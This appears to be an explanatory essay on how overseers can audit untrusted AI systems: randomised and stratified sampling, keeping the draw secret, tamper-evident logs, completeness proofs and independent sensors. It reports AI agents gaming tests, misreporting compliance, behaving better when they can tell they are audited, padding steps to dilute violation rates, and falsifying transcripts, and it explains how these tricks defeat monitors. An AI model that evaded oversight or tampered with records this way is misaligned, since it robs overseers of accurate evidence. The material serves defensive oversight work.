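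In an experiment reported in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), AI models could pass programming tests by writing code that only worked for the cases tested or by editing the tests, though their instructions forbade both. 33% of solutions disguised a special case as a general rule, and 22% of the models' reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. A reviewer who skimmed such code might well approve it.

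*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) considers the extreme case of this problem. Suppose a reviewer sorts everything she sees into categories such as "normal driving" and "speeding". A system that can draw the same distinctions can choose any action within a category without her noticing the difference. The paper proves that harder test questions don't fix this, because they change what the system shows but not what she can tell apart. The investigation of OpenAI's agents encountered a milder version of the problem. A random sample of 50 transcripts would have had about a 98% chance of including a falsified one, but the scan for deception missed the falsified passages.

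### Larger units and unequal chances

An overseer can improve her chances of catching an act split across recordings by sampling blocks of consecutive recordings instead of single ones. Suppose the manager divides the archive into 1,000 blocks of ten and watches ten blocks chosen at random. She still watches 100 recordings, but if both halves of the gate incident fall in one block, her chance of seeing both rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

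The disadvantage is that recordings in the same block tend to resemble one another. If 500 violations are scattered evenly, she is about as likely to find one in ten blocks as in a hundred single recordings. If they all happened during a few bad shifts and fill 50 blocks, her chance of drawing any of them falls from 99% to 40%. Large units therefore suit acts that unfold over time, but when violations are visible at a glance and may come in clusters, small units work better.

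The unit should also be one that the system can't multiply. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), a paper on random audits of AI agents, points out that an agent controls how many steps it takes. If it completes 1,000 tasks of ten steps each and breaks a rule once in each of 100 tasks, the violation rate is 1% per step. If it pads every task with harmless steps until it has a hundred, the rate drops to 0.1% per step, although the same 100 tasks contain a violation. A warehouse system that cuts its footage into shorter files would lower the violation rate per recording in the same way.

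An overseer who audits single steps can correct for the dilution by multiplying the rate per step by the average number of steps per task, which gives 10% in both cases. The result is an upper limit on the share of tasks with a violation, because it counts a task twice if the agent broke two rules in it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that in one of their experiments, this method would have given figures around 37% when the true share was 22%.

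An overseer who knows where violations are likely can also catch them more often with a sample of the same size. In *stratified* sampling, she divides the record into groups and draws a set number from each. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 recordings come from the loading bay, and 45 of the 50 violations happened there. If the manager watches 80 recordings from the bay and 20 from everywhere else, instead of 100 drawn from the whole record, her chance of seeing at least one violation rises from 40% to 98%. If she has guessed wrong and all 50 happened elsewhere, it falls to 11%.

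The groups should be based on facts that the system can't change, such as which camera made a recording. If they are based on the system's own labels, it can put its violations in the group that gets the fewest reviews.

When recordings have unequal chances of selection, the raw share of violations in the sample is misleading. If the manager finds four violations in the bay and none elsewhere, 4% of her sample is bad, which suggests 400 violations in the archive. But she watched one in every 12.5 bay recordings, so each violation there stands for 12.5, and the estimate is 50. A violation found elsewhere would stand for 450, because she watched only 20 of those 9,000 recordings. This method of dividing each finding by its chance of selection goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. It works only if every item has a known chance of selection above zero, so it cannot account for violations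 in the canteen if she never samples recordings from there.

She might also watch a recording because of a tip or a suspicion. Those reviews are useful, but she has to keep them separate from the random sample for this arithmetic to hold.

### Keeping the draw secret until the system has acted

A random draw stops the system from choosing the sample, but the system can still behave differently on the sampled cases if it learns the result in time. If it knew which 100 trips the manager would watch, it could drive carefully on those and take short cuts on the other 9,900. She would learn almost nothing about those other trips from her recordings, even though the recordings were genuine and randomly chosen.

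Zhu and colleagues work out how large this error can be. In their model, an AI agent carries out a series of episodes, such as summarising an inbox, and the overseer audits each with probability $\varepsilon$, the *audit rate*. The agent's *distinguishability*, $D$, measures how well it can tell, before it acts, whether the overseer will audit an episode. Any test the agent applies to what it sees may come out positive more often in audited episodes than in unaudited ones, or less often, and $D$ is the largest such difference in frequency that any test could produce. It is 0 if the agent sees nothing that depends on whether the overseer will audit, and 1 if the agent can always tell.

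Let $\mu_1$ be the rate of violations in audited episodes and $\mu_0$ the rate in unaudited ones. The true overall rate is $\varepsilon\mu_1+(1-\varepsilon)\mu_0$, but the audits show only $\mu_1$ on average. The estimate is therefore too low by

$$\varepsilon\mu_1+(1-\varepsilon)\mu_0-\mu_1=(1-\varepsilon)(\mu_0-\mu_1)\le(1-\varepsilon)D$$

The last step holds because the agent can behave differently in the two kinds of episode only to the extent that it can tell them apart. In the worst case, the error is exactly $(1-\varepsilon)D$.

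If the overseer audits 20% of episodes and the agent can always tell which ones, the estimated violation rate could be too low by as much as 80 percentage points. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues tell an artificial agent which of 500 episodes the overseer will audit. The agent leaks a security code in 79.2% of all episodes, but never in an audited one. The violation rate estimated from the audits is 0.0%, with an upper limit of 6.1%. If $D$ were 0.1, the estimate could still be 8 points too low, so the true rate might be 9% when the measured rate is 1%.

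Auditing more often is a poor remedy. If the agent can always tell which episodes are audited, the overseer has to audit 95% of them to reduce the possible error to 5 points. More audits also shrink the margin of error around an estimate that is still wrong, so over a wide range of audit rates, raising the rate makes the stated margin exclude the true value sooner. The overseer can't detect the error from the audits because they contain no information about the unaudited episodes. According to Zhu and colleagues, the best she can do with audited episodes alone is to set an upper bound on $D$ and add the corresponding allowance to her estimate.

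A real agent may exploit its knowledge of audits far less than it could. In one set of measurements, GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a planted instruction to hold back when it was under audit, and it could always tell when it was. Its violation rate was only 7.5 points higher in unaudited episodes, out of a possible 100. The experiments don't establish that a model would hold back under audit without such an instruction. But an overseer can't assume that the gap is small for an untrusted system, and she would need to see unaudited episodes to measure it.

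The simplest way to meet the secrecy condition is to draw the sample after the system has acted. If the manager picks her hundred trips at the end of the month, the system has already finished driving. Nothing it saw while driving could have depended on the draw, so $D$ is zero. The system may know the audit rate and even the exact method of drawing, as long as it can't learn the result before it acts. The manager also needs a fresh random draw each month, because a fixed rule such as "every hundredth trip" would let the system work out the sample in advance.

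However, an audit can't prevent an act that has already happened. An overseer who finds the security code in a sent email can't recall the email. Late audits also need the evidence to survive until the overseer draws the random sample. Zhu and colleagues note that some operators may not keep the data a check needs, and that other checks have to run alongside the agent or determine whether it must ask a person for permission. In those cases the overseer has to make the draw early and keep the result secret from the agent.

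### Cleaner air on monitored days

American air-quality rules give an example of what happens when the people under inspection know the schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether counties keep particulate pollution below a national limit. In its 1993 figures, a monitoring site cost about $41,000 a year with daily readings and $21,000 with readings every sixth day. Many sites therefore followed the six-day schedule, and the EPA published each year's dates in advance.

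*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, and almost zero when the same county had recently had good air. There was no gap around sites monitored daily, and the gap around a site monitored every sixth day disappeared when its monitor was retired.

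The evidence from retired monitors suggests that people cut pollution below its normal level on monitored days and did not shift it to other days. Local governments may have helped coordinate the cuts, since the 346 cities and metropolitan areas that Zou studied were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings on monitored days. These warnings are worthwhile because they ask residents to pollute less, but issuing more of them on monitored days made the official readings lower than pollution on a typical day.

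In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the polluters could always tell which days counted, so $D$ was 1. On average they polluted only slightly less on those days, perhaps because a city can't easily stop most of its pollution for a day. But the gap was largest when the readings could put a county over the limit, which is when the EPA most needed accurate readings. The ground monitors could not have revealed this gap, because six-day sites took no readings on the other days.

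According to Zou, the EPA chose a regular schedule to avoid the administrative cost of a random one. A random schedule that nobody could learn in advance would have stopped people from preparing for particular days, but not from switching a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou found in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that one monitor in Jersey City took readings 33% less often on days with pollution alerts, so a random sample of its readings would also have underrepresented those days.

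### When rare audits deter

An overseer can measure the violation rate without knowing how the system responds to incentives, as long as the random draw stays secret. Whether audits also prevent violations depends on those incentives. The standard economic argument, made by Gary Becker in 1968, is that misconduct is not worthwhile once the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if penalties are large. A person's wealth limits the fine they can pay, but a developer who writes an AI agent's training objective can set the penalty at any size.

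Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, examine when this argument holds for an agent that can hide what it did. In their model, rare audits are enough to make authorised conduct the best choice for every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn the draw before it acts, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task.

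Suppose, for example, that a violation gains the agent 10 points compared with doing the task properly. An audit detects an open violation 90% of the time. The agent can give up 4 of the 10 points to hide the violation, which cuts the chance of detection to 20%. With audit probability $p$ and penalty $S$, the agent's expected gain is $10-0.9pS$ from an open violation and $6-0.2pS$ from a hidden one. The agent behaves only if both are negative. Deterring the hidden violation takes more auditing, and requires $p>30/S$. With a penalty of 3,000 points, auditing slightly more than 1% of tasks is enough. With a penalty of 20, even auditing every task would not deter the agent.

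More auditing can lead an agent that the penalty does not deter to hide more. Take the penalty of 20 points again:

| Audit probability | Value of open violation | Value of hidden violation | Agent's choice | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4 | 5.2 | Violates openly | 18% |
| 40% | 2.8 | 4.4 | Violates and hides it | 8% |

When the number of audits doubles, the agent is caught less than half as often. An overseer who saw only this drop might think the agent was behaving better. Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing deters some violations but leads the agent to hide the remaining ones better, and that it can also increase the harm to third parties from an agent that continues to commit violations.

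If the agent could instead give up 8 points to erase all evidence, it would still gain 2 points whatever the audit rate and penalty. Deterring it would then require changing its options, for instance by making records harder to erase or by rewarding it for stopping when it can't complete a task properly.

The secrecy of the draw also matters more when audits are rare. Suppose the agent can find out whether an audit is coming by giving up 1 point. If it then violates only when no audit is coming, its average gain is $10(1-p)-1$. This is positive unless the overseer audits at least 90% of tasks, and the size of the penalty is irrelevant because the agent never incurs it. An agent therefore gains most from predicting audits when they are rare and the penalties are severe.

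Gans and Holden apply the model to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Many faced tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the grader gave credit only for a correct answer. The worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which would take away no more than the credit for the task, so cheating was never worse than giving up. Because the scoring method was fixed in advance, the agents could also gain by learning about it. In Gans and Holden's view, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, and the conditions that failed were the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw, both of which OpenAI controlled.

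Their working paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed, and their agent knows the true odds of an audit. A system that learns from experience might not know them. If each trip has a 1% chance of an audit, 100 trips will pass without one 37% of the time. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is able to audit at all. Each time no audit comes, the firm doubts it more. After enough missed audits, every firm that weighs its options breaks the rules, even if every inspector who is able to audit is trying as hard as possible.

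An agent may also fail to learn good conduct that would earn it more reward. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies teams in which any witness to an unsafe task can stop it by reporting, but the team then loses its reward. Random audits fine witnesses who stay silent. Suppose each task is worth 1 point and has four witnesses who share one policy, and the expected fines total 1.5 points if all stay silent. The team then does better if the witnesses report. But when everyone is silent, a report by any one of the four would lose the whole reward, and training counts this loss four times. A team that starts out silent more than about 72% of the time therefore drifts towards complete silence. The expected fines would have to total more than 4 points for training to move the team towards reporting from any starting point.

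Experiments tested the prediction with small neural networks that had learned to stay silent. The aim was to stop nearly all unsafe tasks while completing at least 90% of legitimate ones. With the same audit budget, none of 48 runs succeeded when the agents shared one network but acted independently, while all 48 succeeded when a single random draw decided the action for all the agents. An audit scheme that works in theory can therefore fail or succeed because of a training detail unrelated to the audits.

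Evidence on deterrence in large language models is more limited. In the programming experiment, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found that a stated threat of review deterred only one of the models registered for the test from cheating, while one sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. The experiment tested a warning in the instructions rather than training under repeated audits and penalties, so it doesn't refute Gans and Holden. But it suggests that overseers should state the rules plainly before relying on fear of an audit.

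## Knowing that the record is complete before sampling from it

A random draw protects the safety manager only if the list she draws from, called the *sampling frame*, includes every file. In the warehouse, the obvious frame is the archive's index, which the AI system compiles. If the system leaves files showing violations out of the index, the manager will get a curated sample even if she draws fairly, keeps the draw secret, and receives every file she asks for.

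Suppose again that 500 of the 10,000 recordings show violations and that she draws 100 from the index:

| What the index leaves out | Recordings listed | Violations listed | Chance that 100 draws include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 500 | 99.4% |
| 400 violations | 9,600 | 100 | 65% |
| 480 violations | 9,520 | 20 | 19% |
| All 500 violations | 9,500 | 0 | 0% |

The usual arithmetic is correct in every row, but it applies only to the recordings listed in the index. A clean sample from the shortest index is good evidence that few of its 9,500 recordings show a violation, but it provides no evidence about the 500 that are not listed.

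An overseer who knew that the site had made 10,000 recordings would notice if 500 were missing. But the system could restore the number by cutting 500 long, uneventful recordings in two.

She can build a better frame from the site plan and the calendar. The system doesn't control either, so it can't shorten the list she samples from. If the site has 20 cameras and the month has 30 days, the list has 864,000 camera-minutes. She picks one at random and asks for the footage. However, if the cameras record only when something moves, the system can reply that nothing moved. She then needs evidence from the camera itself to tell whether it was idle or the file is missing.

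### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

Each camera can number its recordings and sign the number together with the file. If camera 7's files run from 1 to 211 and from 213 to 500, recording 212 is missing, and the files on either side show roughly when the camera made it.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for monitoring groups of AI agents, applies this idea to tool calls, messages between agents and other channels. Each channel has its own monitor, which numbers the entries so that an omission leaves a gap in the numbering. The guarantee covers only monitored channels, so an agent that finds another way to send a message leaves no gap.

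Sequence numbers can't show that the latest recordings are missing. If the archive stops at number 480, the camera may have made only 480 recordings. A *heartbeat* solves this. Every minute, say, the camera sends the manager's own computer a short signed message with the time and the number of recordings so far. If the month's last heartbeat gives 500, she knows 20 are missing. If the heartbeats stop for 40 minutes on Tuesday, she knows the camera was off or disconnected.

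An overseer who finds a 40-minute gap in a camera's record still doesn't know what happened during it. An AI system that controls the power supply can switch the camera off before a risky job. Heartbeats don't show what a camera is pointed at, so a camera that faces a wall will keep sending them. The camera also has to number its own recordings, because an AI system that assigns the numbers can discard what it doesn't want and then number the rest without a gap.

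A cautious manager can count every missing item in her sample as a violation. If three of her hundred draws are missing and the rest are clean, she records a violation rate of 3%. This is unfair to an honest site with unreliable cameras, but a system then gains nothing by losing a bad recording.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Much of an AI system's record is text on an ordinary disk. Anyone with write access could change entry 212 of a log and leave its number as it was. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. Each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

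$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},e_i)$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function. An edit to entry 212 changes $h_{212}$, which changes $h_{213}$, and so on to the end. An overseer who holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agents' runs, the technique originated in work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents.

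Without the overseer's copy, a system that controls the whole log can edit entry 212 and recompute every fingerprint after it. It can also cut off the end of the log, because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The paper describes a safety screen for AI agents that design genetic sequences, and acknowledges that the current release doesn't publish fingerprints to an outside party.

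*CATP* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions and keeping evidence of them, tested whether an outside auditor could detect entries missing from the end of a log. The log had 600 entries, and the auditor held fingerprints taken at entries 200 and 400. The log still passed the system's own check after being cut to 550 entries or to 350. The auditor could detect the cut to 350, because the log no longer reached entry 400, but not the cut to 550. With a checkpoint every 200 entries, up to 200 of the newest entries can be deleted without the auditor noticing, and a busy agent might write that many in a few minutes.

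To check one entry against a chain's final fingerprint, the overseer needs the rest of the chain as well. A *Merkle tree* makes this much cheaper. The archive hashes every file, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. With four files, the root is

$$H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big)$$

To prove that file 1 belongs to the tree, the archive supplies the file, $h_2$ and $H(h_3,h_4)$, and the overseer recomputes the root. For 10,000 recordings, a proof needs about 14 fingerprints, so she can check one recording without downloading the others.

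*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) extended such trees to logs that keep growing. The paper considers an untrusted logger that stores events for clients. When auditors challenge it, the logger must prove that a given event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one it showed before. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

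In Crosby and Wallach's threat model, the clients that report events are trustworthy, and the guarantee covers only events from before the logger became untrustworthy. Cameras that report directly to an archive fit this model reasonably well, but an agent that writes its own log doesn't, because it is also the client.

Tamper-evident logs can allow lawful deletion. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another authorisation system for agents, erases the contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints and adds an entry recording the erasure. A reviewer can't read the erased contents, but she can see that they existed and that the system erased them under the retention rules. A curator that keeps this kind of log can't explain a missing entry as a routine deletion.

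### Events that never reached the log

All these methods protect entries only after they are written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. It guarantees the integrity of events that reach the recorder, but not that every event reaches it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that no amount of signing can show that a log is complete. If an agent whose logged actions all follow the rules had also broken a rule once without recording it, the log, its signatures and its fingerprints would be identical. An auditor who reads only the agent's log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, so she can't soundly conclude that the agent followed every rule.

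In an invented case that Zhao uses for teaching, an agent's log lists three emails to outsiders and passes every cryptographic check, but the company's mail server shows four. The log alone gives no sign of the fourth email, which the agent may have sent without logging it, or someone else may have sent from the same account.

An experiment with real software had the same result. A *harness* is the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, and it usually writes the log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider and made the harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger kept outside the harness exposed every falsification.

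Reading the logs carefully was a poor substitute for the ledger. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether each aider log was a faithful account of its run, and neither could reliably tell logs with an omitted reply from honest ones. One model rejected 7 of the 14 logs with an omitted reply and 5 of 13 honest logs. The other rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest logs.

Logs can be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran as released, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The resulting logs have no false entries or visible gaps.

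Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A model from another company agreed on fifteen and gave the other framework partial credit. Hash chains would therefore improve on what most of these frameworks do now, but they wouldn't give overseers a complete record.

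### Fixing the record before the draw

A *commitment* is a published fingerprint of the record that fixes its contents before anyone knows which items the overseer will inspect. Without one, a curator that learns the draw can still drop or replace an awkward item and claim that the index was always that way. The Merkle root makes a convenient commitment, and an audit based on it has four steps:

1. At the end of the month, the archive numbers its files, computes the root, and sends the root and the number of files to the manager.
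2. She draws 100 numbers at random.
3. The curator delivers those files, each with its short proof.
4. Her software recomputes the root from each file and compares it with the one she already holds.

She will notice if the curator fails to deliver file 6,041 or delivers a different file. But if the curator left 500 violations out of the archive before step 1, none of the four steps will reveal the omission.

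The draw must also be independent of the commitment. Suppose the site uses the root as the seed for the random number generator. The curator can then reorder the files, compute the new root, see which hundred files that root selects, and try again if they include a violation. With 500 violations in the archive, about one draw in 173 contains none, so the curator needs about 173 attempts on average, which a computer can make in seconds.

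Online storage gives a practical example of committing to a record before sampling from it. A customer who stores a large file on someone else's server wants to know that the server hasn't quietly deleted the parts nobody reads. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes a way to check this without downloading the file. Before uploading it, the customer divides it into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a tag for each one. She keeps only a small, fixed amount of data. Later she names some blocks at random, and the server has to compute a short answer from those blocks and their tags, which it can't do if it has lost any of them.

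If the server has lost 1% of the blocks, a challenge that covers 300 random blocks has a 95% chance of including a missing one, and a challenge that covers 460 has a 99% chance. As with any random sample, these chances hardly depend on the size of the file, and very small losses will usually go undetected.

Because software does the checking, the warehouse manager can test whether thousands of recordings are still in the archive, although she has time to watch only a hundred. The cameras, or another party she trusts, must compute the tags at the moment of recording. If the AI system computes them after selecting recordings, the test proves only that it still has what it chose to keep. Even a perfect result doesn't reveal what any of the recordings show.

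Election officials face a similar problem when they use machines to count votes. A *risk-limiting audit* compares a random sample of paper ballots with the machines' results, and guarantees that a wrong result has at most a stated chance, such as 5%, of going uncorrected. Colorado has run such audits statewide since 2017. Each county first sends the state a manifest of how many ballots are in each box, along with a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the machine's reading of every ballot. State officials then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to get a 20-digit number. A published program uses that number to choose ballots, and county staff compare the paper ballots with the machine's readings.

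The sample size depends on the margin of victory. As a simplified example, suppose the machines report that one candidate won by 2% of the ballots. Misreading one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so if the reported winner really lost, the machines misread at least 1% of the ballots. A random sample of about 300 would include a misread ballot 95% of the time. Real audits need slightly larger samples because their formulas allow for occasional harmless errors. If the sample contains too many errors, officials draw more ballots and may eventually count all of them by hand.

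Anyone can attend the dice roll, run the program and check the list, so nobody has to trust the officials who made the draw. But the manifest is the sampling frame, so a box it omits can never be drawn. Colorado's counties therefore have to keep the manifest independently of the voting machines, and officials can also compare it with the number of people who voted. Warehouse managers rarely have a check as good as the list of voters, which exists before the count and comes from a different process.

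### Proofs that a search returned everything

Overseers often search a record instead of sampling it, and then they need to know that the results include every match. Pang, Jain and colleagues (2005) solved this problem in *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing* for databases in which a trusted owner prepares the data and an untrusted publisher answers queries.

The paper's example is a table of five employees with salaries of 2,000, 3,500, 8,010, 12,100 and 25,000. The owner sorts the table by salary, adds a marker at each end, and signs the entries in a way that shows which ones are neighbours. When a user asks for everyone who earns less than 10,000, the publisher returns the first three employees, with proof that they are consecutive, that nobody comes before them and that the next salary is at least 10,000. To leave out the employee who earns 3,500, the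 publisher would have to prove that 2,000 and 8,010 are neighbours, which is false. To leave out the one who earns 8,010, it would have to prove that the salary after 3,500 is at least 10,000, when it is actually 8,010.

An earlier method by Devanbu and colleagues proved where the answer ended by revealing the next record, here the salary of 12,100. Pang and colleagues prove that the next salary lies outside the range without revealing it. This matters when a user isn't allowed to see higher salaries, and it would also help a site that has to keep some footage private from its reviewers.

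The proof is only as reliable as the data that the owner signed. A warehouse archive could prove that it has returned every trip above 15 kilometres per hour if the forklifts' speedometers supplied and signed the speeds. It could also prove that it has returned every clip labelled "collision". But if the AI system wrote the labels and filed most collisions under "contact event", the manager would miss those clips even though the proof was valid. She should therefore search by time, place or instrument reading where she can, and treat the results of any label search as dependent on how the system chose to describe the clips.

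### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An AI system that expects an audit may try to change the evidence. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found at least 96 transcripts that agents had partly falsified. In an autumn 2026 preprint, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues also discuss agents that alter their own traces.

Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, models the agents' decision to attack. (A mean field game describes a large crowd in which each member responds to the crowd as a whole.) An agent in the model already has a correct answer, but got it by cheating. It believes with probability $\pi$ that the grader will check how it got the answer and reject it. If the agent attacks, it gets the chance to alter its own record at rate $\psi$, which would save its score from a strict grader. It also expects to be caught at rate $\eta$ and score nothing, which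 matters only if the grader would have accepted the answer anyway. Leaving aside a term for what agents gain by helping one another, an attack pays when

$$\pi\psi>(1-\pi)\eta,\quad\text{that is,}\quad \pi>\frac{\eta}{\psi+\eta}$$

With $\eta=0.5$ and $\psi=1$, an agent attacks if it thinks the chance of a check is above 33%. If better security cuts $\psi$ to 0.1, the threshold rises to 83%. If agents can't alter the record, alone or together, an attack is worthwhile only if the agent is certain of a check.

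In this model, a more credible audit makes tampering more attractive only when agents can access the record. Overseers should therefore secure the record before they announce the audit, for example by having the software send each entry immediately to a server where the agent has no account.

Graber concedes that the result for an unreachable record is "close to definitional", because an attack in the model can only alter the record. Nobody has measured what the agents believed about their chances, and the basic version of the model doesn't reproduce when they joined the attack. The argument for secure storage doesn't depend on those details, since an agent gains nothing by attacking a record it can't change. But secure storage doesn't stop the agent from doing forbidden work where nothing records it.

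### What auditors and the law require

Financial auditors have long depended on documents prepared by the company they are auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them.

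Testing a record for completeness works in the opposite direction from testing it for authenticity. An auditor checking that recorded sales took place picks entries from the books and looks for outside evidence of each. To find missing sales, she starts from the outside evidence, such as customers' confirmations, and looks for each sale in the books, because no sample drawn from the books can reveal a sale that was left out of them. The warehouse manager could likewise pick deliveries from her customers' receipts and ask for the footage of each.

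The PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) describes an amendment covering electronic documents, such as bank statements, that come from an outsider but reach the auditor through the company. For financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. A genuine camera recording that reaches the manager through the curator raises the same concern.

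*Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), by the PCAOB's staff, describes common failures by auditors to test whether companies' data is complete. Problems with testing accuracy and completeness made up 17% of the deficiencies from the 2021 and 2022 inspections.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to keep the system-generated logs they control for at least six months. After a postponement in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as toys.

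These articles are about making and keeping logs. As Zhao points out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system or who should write them. Neither article requires an independent record to compare with the logs or a representative sample for reviewers. The PCAOB's rule does cover what reviewers are shown, because it applies to any company information that an auditor relies on, but only in financial audits. A company could keep every log for six months, let the AI system choose which ones its reviewers read, and still comply with Articles 12 and 26.

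## Sensors the AI system does not control

A sealed and complete archive still contains only what the cameras recorded. If the AI system that runs the warehouse also aims the cameras, the safety manager needs evidence from a device that the system can't aim, switch off or edit. That device might be the power company's electricity meter, or a counter that the site's insurer bolts to the loading-bay door.

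Such a source is an *independent sensor*. The AI system can't influence the sensor's placement, operation or output, except by changing the activity it measures. The exception is necessary because a meter whose reading didn't depend on the forklifts would be useless for monitoring them.

### Four questions about a sensor

To check whether a sensor is independent, the manager can ask:

- Who places it? Whoever picks the spot also picks what the sensor will miss.
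- Who operates it? The operator can switch it off, put off a repair, or set it to ignore small movements.
- Who carries its data? Whoever runs the network can delay a camera's footage or drop it.
- What makes it fail? If one fault stops two sensors, the second is no use as a backup for the first.

The AI system's control over a sensor depends on where the sensor is, how it is operated, how its data is transmitted and, if the system can trigger failures, what causes the sensor to fail. The causes of failure also determine whether two sensors are independent of each other.

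Suppose the insurer's camera and the site's own camera send their footage through the same network switch. If the switch fails, both feeds are lost, and an AI system that manages the network could cut them off on purpose. The insurer can fix this by storing the footage inside its camera and sending it over a mobile connection. Both cameras would still need light, so a power cut at night could leave both with unusable footage.

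If another company's AI model also reviews the footage from the first camera, it might notice a near miss that the first model overlooked or played down. But this adds no new sensor, so both models see only what is in the frame, and the warehouse system has as much influence over the camera as before. The two models may also make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar material.

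A sensor can do well on all four questions and still be easy to avoid, so the manager also has to ask whether the system can work around it. If the insurer's camera covers aisle 3 and the system knows it, the system can send its risky jobs down aisle 4. A counter on the only door to the yard loses much less of its value when the system knows about it, because every forklift bound for the yard has to go through that door.

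### When two sensors miss the same event

Suppose each of two sensors misses 10% of the times a forklift enters a pedestrian area. If their failures are independent, both miss an entry with probability $0.1\times0.1$, or 1%. But thick dust or a network outage might blind both at once, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Let $c$ be the share of entries during which this happens, and let $q$ be each sensor's chance of missing an entry the rest of the time. Each sensor still misses 10% overall, so $c+(1-c)q=0.1$, and the chance that both miss is

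$$c+(1-c)q^2$$

The same reasoning gives the figures for more sensors, if the shared cause blinds all of them:

| Entries during which a shared cause blinds every sensor | Missed by two sensors | Missed by three | Missed by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

As more sensors with the same weakness are added, even a small shared cause soon accounts for nearly all the misses, and the miss rate never falls below $c$. Money for a third camera might be better spent on a sensor that works in dust.

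The manager can't find the shared cause by comparing the two sensors' records. Suppose there were 100 entries and each sensor caught 90. If the sensors failed independently, about 81 entries would appear in both records, and a formula that biologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping would give the right total, $90\times90/81=100$. If dust instead hid five entries from both sensors and each still caught 90, about 85 would appear in both records and the formula would give about 95, leaving out the five hidden entries. She would do better to stage some entries herself, on both dusty and clear days, and count how many each sensor misses.

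All these figures assume that forklifts enter the pedestrian area without regard to the sensors. If the system can choose where violations happen, the cameras may miss far more of them. Suppose each camera covers 90% of the floor and 1% of the floor is out of view of both. If violations are spread evenly, the cameras together miss 1% of them. If the system can move 60% of its violations into the hidden patch, the cameras miss about 60%, and if it can move all of them, the cameras miss them all.

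An overseer of an untrusted system should judge a set of sensors by its coverage at the worst place and time, not by its average coverage. Two cheap cameras that each miss 20% of the floor are safer than two good ones that each miss 10% if only the good cameras' blind areas overlap, because the cheap pair then covers the whole floor.

### Comparing two records of one activity

*Reconciliation* means comparing two separate records of the same activity, so that an omission from either appears as a mismatch. The Hugging Face investigators did this when they traced messages on the agents' board to transcripts.

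Suppose the AI system's log lists 200 forklift trips from the warehouse to the yard one night. Each trip goes through the loading-bay door twice, so the insurer's counter should read 400, but it reads 424. A trip uses about 0.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh), so the power company's meter on the chargers should show about 100 kWh, but it shows 106. The 24 extra passages make 12 round trips, which would use about 6 kWh. Both readings therefore suggest that the log leaves out 12 trips.

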